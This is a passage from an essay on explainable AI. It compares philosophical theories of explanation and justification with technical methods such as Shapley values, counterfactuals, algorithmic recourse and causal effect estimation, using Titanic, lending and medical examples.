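Van Fraassen relied mostly on logic and invented examples. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences and reached several similar conclusions. Two of them appeared earlier in the case for counterfactuals: people ask why one thing happened instead of another (Miller calls the alternative the foil), and they settle for one or two causes. Miller adds that biases influence which causes they pick. Explanations are also social, because speakers adapt them to what they think the listener already believes.

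Miller's remaining finding is that citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes. A statistical generalisation usually leaves people unsatisfied unless they also learn what causes the pattern. If someone told the widow that 82.7 per cent of the men and boys in third class died, she would probably ask why so many died. Any explanation that only reports how a model's probability changed has the same problem.

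Miller complains that most XAI researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He calls this "the inmates running the asylum", because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't. The criticism is fair, but his survey concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, so it is a better guide to what a refused applicant might want than to what a researcher needs. People also may not want the same things from a machine as from each other. Finally, the findings describe people's habits, including biased ones. People tend to settle for one or two causes, but this doesn't show that those are the causes they should hear about.

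### Explanations for a purpose

*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) applies this view to medical AI. Its main example is a model that uses brain scans and a few clinical details to predict whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover within 12 months. The model was right about 88 per cent of patients in data from outside its training set. Eight patients in that data regained consciousness although doctors had scored them below 7 for signs of consciousness, the legal threshold for families to withdraw life support. The model correctly predicted recovery for seven of them. Its developers wrote that its good interpretability would reassure physicians and scientists about the significance of its different predictors.

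Nyrup and Robinson think that calling a model explainable has no definite meaning until someone specifies the audience and the purpose. By their definition, a model or prediction is explainable in a given context to the extent that the explainer can convey information that lets the audience draw the inferences it needs for the purposes at issue.

The definition depends on the idea that understanding is an ability to draw useful inferences, which a person can lack despite knowing many facts. Whether someone understands a thing also depends on their purpose. When Mo says he understands his fridge, he may mean only that he can use it to keep food fresh. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it, because he now wants to repair it. Nyrup and Robinson therefore recommend asking who needs the explanation and why, which inferences those people must be able to draw, what information would let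 them do so, and who will supply it.

A family deciding about life support might need to know how often the model of recovery has been wrong about similar patients. A doctor might need to know when a scan is so unusual that the prediction is unreliable. A list of the most important predictors could be more useful to a scientist than to the family or the doctor. Nyrup and Robinson cite a tool that Sendak and colleagues built to detect sepsis. The clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They were not interested in what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same.

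Nyrup and Robinson's definition is useful for making claims about explainability more precise, but somebody still has to choose the purpose. Under the definition, the purpose comes from the conversation in which someone makes or assesses the claim, not directly from the audience's wishes. A hospital could truthfully call its model explainable for the purpose of checking data entry, even if families wanted something quite different. Nyrup and Robinson rightly count it as an advantage that their framework exposes such disagreements, but it cannot settle them.

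Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, classifies explanations by what they would help someone to change. The classification relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if manipulating X would change Y or its probabilities. Yao distinguishes four types:

- Diagnostic explanations describe a model's inner mechanisms.
- Explication explanations make its output understandable.
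- Expectation explanations give stable generalisations about its behaviour.
- Role explanations justify its use by describing its place in a social setting.

Two people can ask why a model classifies images as it does and need different explanations. Someone who wants to change its output for a group of similar images should look at which features matter in those images. Someone who wants to change how it classifies across different datasets might look at how the labels are distributed. Yao argues that neither explanation replaces the other, just as describing how electrons move through a processor does not replace explaining what a program does.

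The reference to change helpfully limits what can count as relevant. If changing an alleged cause would have made no difference to the outcome, there is little reason to accept it as an explanation. The change need not still be possible. Filling the Titanic's lifeboats would have saved lives, even though nobody can fill them now. Role explanations fit this scheme least well, because a good reason for using a model need not affect its output. They seem closer to justifications than to causal explanations.

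### Whether any satisfying story counts

If context determines what counts as an explanation, it may seem that any story will do as long as it satisfies the person who asked. The worry is that such a story could be false, or true but irrelevant.

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, press the charge of irrelevance. The argument is easiest to follow in the version given by Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. Take any two true statements, such as B, "he got no place in a lifeboat", and A, "Paris is the capital of France". Let the contrast class X contain B and its denial, and define the relevance relation so that it connects A with this question and nothing else:

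X = {B, not-B}

R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}

Van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limit on the relevance relation R, so "because Paris is the capital of France" is now the only direct answer to why the man got no place. By the same method, any truth could explain any other. In Kitcher and Salmon's own example, someone asks why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and takes the influence of the stars as the relevance relation. The answer could then be an accurate list of the positions of the planets.

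Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this objection misreads van Fraassen, as Alan Richardson had already pointed out. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first limits the possible factors, and the questioner's interests then select among them. Since astrology is not accepted science, he can reject the question about Kennedy. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstood the role of context. But Kitcher and Salmon had also argued that any adequate limit would force van Fraassen to admit that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe, which his wider philosophy of science denies.

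Lloyd and Anderson are right that van Fraassen did not intend to let anything count. But he states the limit in his prose, not in his formula, and doesn't specify what makes a factor scientifically relevant. His best-known example shows why this matters. The height of a tower normally explains the length of its shadow, not the reverse. In van Fraassen's story, a man builds a tower high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he first declared his love. In that context, van Fraassen argues, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. Kitcher objects that the shadow is informative here only because we can learn about the builder's plans from it. Those plans came before the tower and helped to cause it, so the change of context has not reversed the order of causes.

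Kitcher seems about right that van Fraassen's theory is valuable as an account of how answers fit questions, but needs a separate account of which relations are genuinely relevant. Lewis provides one for particular events by requiring the answer to give information about the event's causal history. For a model, relevance is often easier to establish than it was for the stars and Kennedy's death, because one can change an input and observe whether the output changes.

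False stories are less of a problem for the theory. In van Fraassen's account, a direct answer includes the claim that its reason, A, is true, so it fails if A is false, however much it pleases the listener. Lewis lists several ways in which an explanation can be unsatisfactory. It may be false, give too little information, rest on a lucky guess, repeat what the listener knows, address the wrong part of the history, be too confusing to follow or leave an earlier mistake uncorrected. Some of these depend on the listener, but the truth of the information does not. If someone hopes to hear that the CIA was behind an event, Lewis thinks that telling him so has no merit unless it is true. He thinks a good answer addresses the person's question, even if that means telling him that the CIA was not involved.

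Nyrup and Robinson compare misleading explanations to lies. A lie works only because people generally expect assertions to be true, and a misleading explanation works only because people expect explanations to improve their understanding. Yao similarly treats accuracy and understanding as separate standards, so an explanation can meet one without meeting the other.

A question determines which facts are relevant, but not whether an answer is true. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her and accepted her neighbour, the differences between them become relevant. Whether her late payments explain the different outcomes depends on how the bank made its decisions. If they don't, a letter that gives them as the reason is wrong, even if she finds it convincing.

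An answer can also be true and causally relevant without answering the question asked. Kitcher recalls the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. A lender could similarly evade the question of a rejected applicant who asks why it accepted a colleague with the same income. It could truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her if she had earned more. Checking this statement against the model would confirm that it is correct but would not reveal the evasion. The applicant could notice the evasion at once, which is a good reason to let her choose the comparison.

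## The view that people need justification more than explanation

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that much of the demand for explanations of AI is misplaced. It holds that someone subject to an automated decision needs a justification, meaning grounds for thinking the decision acceptable, and can often do without an account of how the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a parent who asks a child why he threw a rock at a window. The parent wants to know why he thought it was acceptable, not how he bent down, picked up the rock and judged the distance.

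### Motives and good reasons

The argument starts from a distinction in the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. In one example, John gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows that the donation service will test for it. This reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his own doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

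Babic and colleagues think that post hoc explanations supply neither kind of reason. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, LIME's linear approximation gives weights for his income and debts. It would give different weights for another applicant, Stacey, because one straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere. Steve expects to learn what led the system to refuse him, but he gets a rationalisation instead. He doesn't get a normative reason either, because approximating a model has no reliable connection with whether the refusal was right.

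Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, had already called such explanations "insincere-by-design". They also pointed out that the explanations are not unique, because someone has to choose how to measure closeness to the original case, how much complexity to allow and what type of simple model to fit, and mathematics does not settle these choices. Babic compared such an explanation, at a 2022 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, to a court clerk saying that a judge denied a prisoner parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt.

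This is a good criticism of simplified models but a weaker one of counterfactuals, which a computer can check against the original model. A neural network's outputs have causes, even if the network has no motives, and researchers sometimes find those causes, as they did by swapping Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. But nobody can yet do this routinely for decisions about people.

Babic and colleagues also argue that a perfect explanation would not be enough. If a hospital's model predicts when a patient will die, explaining the prediction does not settle whether to tell the patient. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donated kidneys that is fair except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood it would trust it less. Similarly, any passenger on the imaginary second ship could have read the table that assigned lifeboat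 seats and still demanded to know why predicted survival should decide who got a seat.

### Tom's place in the queue

Babic and colleagues illustrate what they would require instead with the example of Tom, who needs a kidney and learns that an automated system has placed him low on the waiting list. Whoever runs the system would have to give him moral reasons for his place. These might include how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he and the other patients could expect. Some considerations, such as race or religion, should perhaps never count, whatever the consequences. They consider an algorithm justifiable if there is a "sufficiently acceptable ethical justification" for the expected benefits and harms of using it.

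They leave open which moral theory to apply, but think some results would be very hard to defend. Suppose the first 50 places on the list go to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the next 50 to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. A random draw could have produced this order without favouring anyone. Such a draw might be an acceptable way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, but it seems a bad way to allocate kidneys in ordinary circumstances.

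Babic and colleagues compare justification to what an American appeals court does. The appeals judge asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound, not whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. A justification can therefore be written after the decision without being dishonest, because it isn't meant to report what caused the decision. Babic and colleagues think people rather than programs should write justifications, since facts about what most people prefer cannot establish what is right.

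Babic and colleagues would not require a justification for every decision. Justifying each prediction in high-speed financial trading would make no sense, but a patient who is refused scarce medical care has a strong claim to a justification. For decisions in between, people could apply for one. Having to give reasons exposes powerful institutions to criticism, gives society a chance to reconsider a rule, and shows respect for the person who lost out. They accept that institutions could use justifications merely to placate people, and say that this would be a bad reason to provide them.

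The proposal depends on explanation more than it first appears to. If Tom's race must never count, somebody has to find out what the system's output depends on. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may still be acceptable if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses more cases among Black patients. The hospital can't tell whether its rule is justified until it has explained the difference, although a statistical study might explain it better than LIME.

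### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors and patients rely on paracetamol although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues attribute this trust to clinical trials and to the regulators and hospitals that support them. The philosopher Alex London had made a similar comparison in 2019. According to Buijsman's *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), London observed that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and that after half a century of use it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

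London also argued that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. When causes are this poorly understood, London would rather rely on a model that has done well in careful tests than on a less accurate one that people can explain.

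This gives London a reply to the case of the pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The link held for patients who received the hospital's usual care, so the mistake would have been to use the model to decide who needed that care. London would therefore restrict each model to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate. This seems sensible, though doctors could recognise the danger in that case because they could read the model's rule about asthma.

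Buijsman objects that a drug is different from a decision. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it had helped patients with similar symptoms. A diagnostic model takes over part of her judgement, so it is more like the doctor than the drug. London could answer that the doctor also has a reason to follow the model, namely its record with similar patients. That record is a good reason to adopt the model, but relying on it for a particular patient assumes that the patient resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter.

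### Other ways to meet the same needs

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the idea that opaque algorithms pose a general "black box problem". According to Buijsman, Krishnan argues that people can usually get what they want from interpretability in other ways. If they want grounds for believing a model's outputs, its reliability may be enough, since some philosophers hold that any belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. If they are worried about discrimination, they can examine the model's results and training data.

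Krishnan also considers how to combine a model's answer with a person's. If a doctor and a model reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, their agreement should increase confidence in the diagnosis more than if both had used the same evidence. Researchers can find out what evidence a model uses by testing it, without following its calculations.

This argument is persuasive against demanding an explanation of a model's mechanism for every purpose. But testing which features a model responds to produces an input-output explanation, so Krishnan's alternative still involves explanation. Buijsman adds that if the doctor and the model use the same signs but disagree, a list of those signs won't show which of the two weighted them better. Two doctors who disagreed in this way would ask for each other's reasons.

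Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision must be explained depends on the harm it can do, not on the person or system that makes it. People don't have to explain everything they do, but they should be able to explain hitting someone. A program that plays the board game Go wrongs no one by making brilliant moves that nobody understands.

Robbins does think that a bank should explain why it refused a loan. He concludes that opaque machine learning should not make such decisions, and that banks should use either people or programs with handwritten rules. Babic and colleagues are much less strict, and would allow an opaque model if it were reliable and its use justifiable.

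The "catch" in Robbins's title is that an explanation helps someone to challenge a decision only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. If she does, he argues, programmers could write those considerations into an ordinary program, and machine learning would be unnecessary. Babic and colleagues reply that a law school might agree to consider only college grades and entrance exam scores without knowing how best to combine them. Buijsman points out that people can recognise good driving without being able to write down rules for it. These replies seem to refute the catch, but they don't affect Robbins's more important point that the need for an explanation depends on the decision's stakes.

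### How much an explanation improves a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a stated task. Researchers must first specify the available actions, the facts that are uncertain, and a score for each combination of the two. They can then calculate how well an ideal user would do, meaning someone who knows all the relevant probabilities and always picks the action with the best expected score. With information V, this user's average score is:

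R(V) = Eᵥ [ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

Here s is the uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has a disease, a is an action, and u(a, s) is the score for taking that action given that fact. For each piece of information v, the ideal user works out the expected score of every action and chooses the action with the highest. Eᵥ averages these highest scores over all the cases.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy scores 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses scans to rate 50 of 100 patients as high risk, of whom 35 are ill, and the other 50 as low risk, of whom 5 are ill. Without the scans or ratings, an ideal user would do no biopsies and score 50, since doing a biopsy on everyone would score only 40. With the ratings, she would do biopsies on only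 the high-risk patients, scoring 35 for them and 25 for the rest, a total of 60.

Now suppose a program adds a heat map showing which parts of each scan affected the rating. It calculates the map entirely from the scan and the prediction, so an ideal user who has both can already work out anything the map could tell her about the disease. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any explanation calculated in this way:

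R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

If the scans contain nothing useful beyond the ratings, the ideal user scores 60 with or without the map. This kind of explanation can help only people who do worse than the ideal user. For example, a doctor might test just 30 of the high-risk patients, in effect at random, because she can't see why the model rated the others as high risk. She would score 21 for the biopsies and 35 for everyone else, a total of 56. If seeing the map leads her to test ten more, her score rises to 58.

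The information could therefore raise the starting score of 50 by at most 10 points, which Guo and colleagues call the theoretic value of explanation. Without the map, the doctor missed only 4 of those points, which is the human-complementary value. The map raised her score by 2 points, which is its behavioural value. Researchers can estimate the first two values before showing anyone an explanation, and if either is tiny, the task is a poor test of whether explanations help.

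Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found a theoretic value of about 0.12 per patient, roughly a quarter of the score without any information. However, they used a rule-based program to infer the doctors' decisions from radiology reports, so the example demonstrates the method better than it shows how doctors behave.

They also tested explanations taken from inside a model. A language model standing in for a human auditor looked at the first model's most important internal features (here, patterns of activity) and judged whether its developers had trained it on toxic comments. Three of these features contained nearly all the useful information, but the simulated auditor made little use of it. Its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 points with five.

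This way of measuring value counts only what the score includes. A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagines a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure, and who approves the loan anyway. If the score counts only repayments, the approval may look like a worse decision. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the stated task leaves out something that matters.

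The proof also assumes that the user has the model's inputs. Applicants who are refused usually don't know what the bank has on file, so even a perfectly rational applicant may learn something if the bank tells her that it recorded her income as £30,000.

### Explanations for questioning a model

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, distinguish "BLUE" explanations, which help customers or patients decide whether to accept an output, from "RED" explanations, which help developers and auditors find faults. An explanation for a patient should be simple, but one for a developer can be complicated as long as it is faithful to the model and helps improve it. Biecek and Samek think the field has focused too much on the public, even though common methods such as LIME are hard to understand without technical knowledge.

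The purpose also affects how researchers should test an explanation. They often compare a tumour detector's heat map with the area a medical expert has outlined. If the two don't match, the heat map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model is using the wrong part of the image. A developer would want to know if the model is doing this, and a survey asking patients whether they found the map convincing would not tell her. Biecek and Samek recommend examining a model with several methods, since each may reveal a different aspect of its behaviour.

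This fits quite well with the view that the public needs justifications. Developers could use explanations to find faults, and the institution could use what they learned to defend or abandon the model. But *Explain to Question not to Justify* is a position paper and does not test whether explanations help developers find more faults. An institution also cannot always keep developers and the public apart as audiences. If a developer finds that a fault led to refused loans, the people affected have an obvious interest in hearing about it.

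### What a good test record leaves out

A model's test record describes its performance over many cases. If a lender's model is right about 95 per cent of 10,000 applicants, it is wrong about 500, and no applicant can tell from that figure whether she is one of the 500. Krishnan might recommend software that flags unusual cases. Buijsman replies that the software would not distinguish unusual cases the model handled sensibly from those it got badly wrong. An explanation might allow a reader who knew enough about the subject to tell them apart.

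In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) relates arguments from reliability to John Rawls's account of imperfect procedural justice. On this account, a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Legal systems with good procedures still allow appeals, because a court may have failed to follow those procedures in a particular case.

Even an appeal might not help someone whose records are wrong, because the appeals courts that Babic and colleagues take as their model generally accept the trial court's findings of fact. If a clerk had incorrectly entered an applicant's income as £30,000, she could lose such an appeal, since the bank's rule might be fair and its reason for refusing her sound for someone with that income. She would still need an explanation to find the mistake.

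A test record also can't show that a rule is fair. On the second ship, a test could confirm that the model predicted deaths accurately without showing that people with poor prospects should drown. Durán and Jongsma, who defend relying on opaque medical systems, require more than accuracy on a test. Buijsman illustrates their position with a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it scored well, it would not count as reliable, because experts reject faces as evidence of criminality. But an indicator can be reliable and still be unfair to use, as a postcode might be in lending. This objection doesn't apply to Babic and colleagues, who require moral reasons as well as reliability.

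Explanations may also help people produce justifications. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can give clinicians a better practical understanding of a system and help them justify decisions they made with it. Buijsman adds that people may make wrong decisions even with an accurate model, by following its mistakes or ignoring its good advice.

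Buijsman proposes that somebody should be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the model. For example, a doctor could let an opaque model draw her attention to part of a scan, then decide based on what she sees there herself. Buijsman would avoid uses in which the model effectively decides and a person only checks the output. This would meet Robbins's demand for explained decisions without excluding opaque models from important work. The proposal is harder to apply where the model finds patterns that no person can see, because the doctor's only reason for her decision would then be that the model is usually right.

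## Does explaining a model explain what happened in the world?

A model can rely heavily on a feature that played no part in causing the outcome it predicts. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants good predictions, but it can mislead anyone who takes the model's most important feature to be the cause of the outcome. The different views of explanation conflict here because an explanation can describe the model accurately and still be wrong about why something happened.

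### How a feature can predict without causing

Two things can rise and fall together because they have a common cause. Ice cream sales and shark attacks both go up in hot weather, so a model could use either to predict the other. A feature can also be a proxy for a real cause. Fare ranked first in Broussard's Titanic model, but paying more for the same cabin would not have put a passenger any closer to the lifeboats.

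Information can also leak from the result into the features. Suppose someone added a column to the passenger list for whether searchers had recovered a person's body. A model would learn that everyone with a "yes" in this column died, but the recovery came after the death.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a real cause because the model hardly uses it. A model that predicts who survived the Titanic would hardly use sex if it could use lifeboat numbers, but sex was a large part of why some people had a lifeboat number and others didn't.

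Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, separates several questions that are easy to confuse. One is what caused a model to give one output rather than another. Another is how the things its features represent affect each other in the world, such as how income and postcode interact. A third is what a particular person can change. A bank can answer the first by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, but this won't answer the other two.

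### Two kinds of Shapley value

The Shapley calculation needs predictions for when only some of a person's features are known, but most models can't run with features missing. Somebody has to decide how to fill the gaps, and there are two common ways:

observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here f is the model, S the set of known features, x_S the person's values for them, and E an average. The observational version averages the model's predictions over people who share the known features. The interventional version keeps the known features and fills in the rest from the whole population, including people who are nothing like this person. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two give the same result only when the features are independent.

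*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example from earlier work. In half of all months, shark attacks and ice cream sales are both high, and in the other half both are low. A model predicts a high profit (1) if sales are high and a low profit (0) if they are low. It does not use shark attacks. In a month when both are high, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between sales and shark attacks.

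In the observational version, learning that attacks are high raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, because sales are always high in those months. If sales come first, attacks add nothing:

φ(attacks) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

φ(sales) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

In the interventional version, setting attacks to high leaves sales at their usual mixture, so the expected prediction stays at 0.5:

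φ(attacks) = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

φ(sales) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

The observational version therefore gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. The interventional version avoids this, but only by running the model on months with many shark attacks and low ice cream sales, which never occur in the data. A complicated model may give strange predictions for such months.

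This problem arises even in a table as simple as the Titanic one, because sex and class are correlated in it. For example, only 23 of the 885 crew were women. The values of −9.5 points for the third-class man's sex and −5.5 for his class are observational, while the interventional values are −8.5 and −6.5.

The word "interventional" can mislead, because the method changes the model's inputs, not the world. A second model could predict profits from shark attacks alone and be right every month. Its interventional Shapley values would attribute the whole half-point to shark attacks. That would be correct about the model, but a company would be making a serious mistake if it took it as business advice.

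### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend interventional values, which are "true to the model", for learning how a particular model behaves. For using the model to learn about a natural process, they recommend observational values, because these spread credit among correlated features.

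In their first case, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by either interventional or observational Shapley values. Then they replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the observational one sometimes picked features that the model barely used.

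The test strongly favours the winner. For a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is:

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

A feature's interventional value here is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. That is exactly how much the model's score changes when the feature is set to its average, so the ranking based on these values was almost certain to win. The result supports using interventional values to explain this lender's model, but it doesn't show that any applicant could make the changes, or that she would be more likely to repay if she did.

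The second case is about finding genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity from patients, but simulated the drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, so they knew the right answer. They trained a type of linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40, because a true cause that the model ignored could still receive credit through its correlation with a gene the model used.

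This makes observational values useful for deciding which genes to test next, but a gene can receive credit without affecting the response, just as the sharks did. "True to the data" means true to the correlations in the data. Chen and colleagues also got a similar benefit by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes and using interventional values. This took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

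Giving credit to features a model doesn't use can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years using health survey data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with features such as waist measurement. Similarly, observational values could reveal that a lender's model depends indirectly on race after the lender has removed race from the data, though one could also check the correlations directly.

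### Changing the inputs and changing the world

The difference between the model and the world has practical consequences for recourse, the steps someone can take to obtain a better decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model approves a loan when:

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

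Her total is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would be that she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000, and both statements are true of the model.

But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a raise would also increase her savings:

savings = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects her savings. Now, 30 per cent of her salary is $22,500, so U must be $2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000 and U stays the same, her savings become 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. Her score is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough. She needs a raise of $10,000 (13.3 per cent; the paper gives 14) instead of $25,000, because each extra dollar of salary adds one point directly and another 1.5 through her savings.

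The example is simplified. Her savings would not jump by $3,000 on the day of the raise, and she would presumably keep saving from her old salary too. But the target in the counterfactual explanation is clearly much harder than the one she needs to meet, because the explanation treats salary and savings as though one could change without the other.

Changes based on counterfactual explanations can also fail. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, farmers want a better rice harvest, and the counterfactual is a paddy on higher ground. Every 100 metres of height lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which may cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation generally guarantees the set of features it describes only if the named features don't affect any others.

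They would therefore search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, instead of the closest set of features. Their method infers the person's fixed circumstances from her data, as with U above, changes what she would act on, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether the model would approve the result. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) adds that such a recommendation also provides an explanation, because simulating the action reveals a set of features that the model would accept, whereas an explanation does not provide a recommendation.

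A change can get the applicant approved without making her better able to repay. She could borrow $5,000 from her brother and leave it in her account until the lender had checked the balance. This would raise her savings to $30,000 and get her the loan, although she would be deeper in debt. Her bank balance is a cause of the model's decision, but raising it this way wouldn't help her make the payments.

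### Estimating causes from a table

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to estimate causes directly from data, without explaining a predictive model first. For each feature, their method estimates how much the outcome would change if someone set that feature high rather than low:

τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / σ_Y

Y is the outcome and σ_Y is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. The values +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's average. The word "do" means that someone sets the feature to a value, as in an experiment, instead of finding people who already have that value.

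Real tables rarely come with the correct answers. Flaxman and colleagues therefore generated artificial ones from 11 families of causal models, calculated the true effects, and trained a neural network to predict them from the table alone. They compared FADO with SHAP, a widely used method for computing Shapley values, on five small patterns of cause and effect:

| How the feature is related to the outcome | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
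|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the outcome directly | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| It shares a common cause with the outcome, which is also in the table | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| It causes the outcome through another feature in the table | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| The outcome causes it | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| The outcome and another feature both cause it | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP gave the same score to a direct cause of the outcome and to a consequence of that outcome. It gave a score of almost zero to the cause that worked through another feature. The same would happen to sex in a Titanic model that included lifeboat numbers. FADO separated causes from non-causes in all five patterns, though it estimated the direct effect at half its true size.

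Flaxman and colleagues also tested both methods on 500 new artificial systems in each of eight settings. The correlation with the true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP's scores and from 0.79 to 0.98 for FADO's. Simply measuring how strongly each feature was correlated with the outcome did at least as well as SHAP in every setting. SHAP is designed to explain predictions, so its low figures are not really errors, but they suggest how wrong someone could be if they read its rankings as causes.

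The artificial systems were of the same general kinds that FADO had trained on, and FADO did worse in a test with real outcomes. A company had randomly sent some customers an e-mail about men's clothing and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added several misleading columns to the data, including one that was the outcome with some noise added. SHAP ranked this leaked column first. FADO made a similar mistake, estimating the column's effect as 1.03 when the true effect was zero. It estimated the e-mail's effect as −0.01, but the effect measured in the trial was 0.22.

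FADO's estimates of the treatment effect correlated at 0.85 with the trial results on data from 124 other randomised trials, with no columns added. A method designed for single treatments reached 0.96. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features rather than for measuring effect sizes, and the e-mail test is a good reason to be careful even with the rankings. FADO also estimates average effects, so it could not be used to explain why a particular applicant had fallen behind on her payments.

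### Why did this outcome occur?

Lee and colleagues address single events. They start from David Lewis's idea that an explanation gives information about an event's causal history, and turn it into a formal query. Whoever asks must specify the outcome, the variables that may appear in the answer, and the facts already observed. For any set of variables Z, they define its effect on this particular case as:

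effect(Z) = E[ Y − Y(Z′) | everything observed ]

Y is the actual outcome, and Y(Z′) is the outcome the same case would have had if the variables in Z had taken their values from another case chosen at random. Counterfactual Shapley values then divide the total effect among the variables by averaging over every ordering of them, as before.

They consider sets of variables because changing one at a time can miss a cause. If it is raining and the sprinkler is on, removing either one alone would leave the grass wet, but removing both would not.

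The condition "everything observed" makes the answer about one person. In another example, Alice has a flu shot but catches flu anyway. Suppose, in an invented population, that 91 per cent of people would catch flu without the shot and 1 per cent with it. Suppose also that the shot never causes flu and that 10 per cent of people have had it. Overall, 82 per cent catch flu. Both ordinary kinds of Shapley value compare the 1 per cent risk for people with the shot to this average, giving the shot −0.81. This is a fair summary of what the shot does for people in general. But because the shot never causes flu, anyone who catches flu despite having it would also have caught flu without it. The shot therefore made no difference to Alice, and its counterfactual Shapley value is zero.

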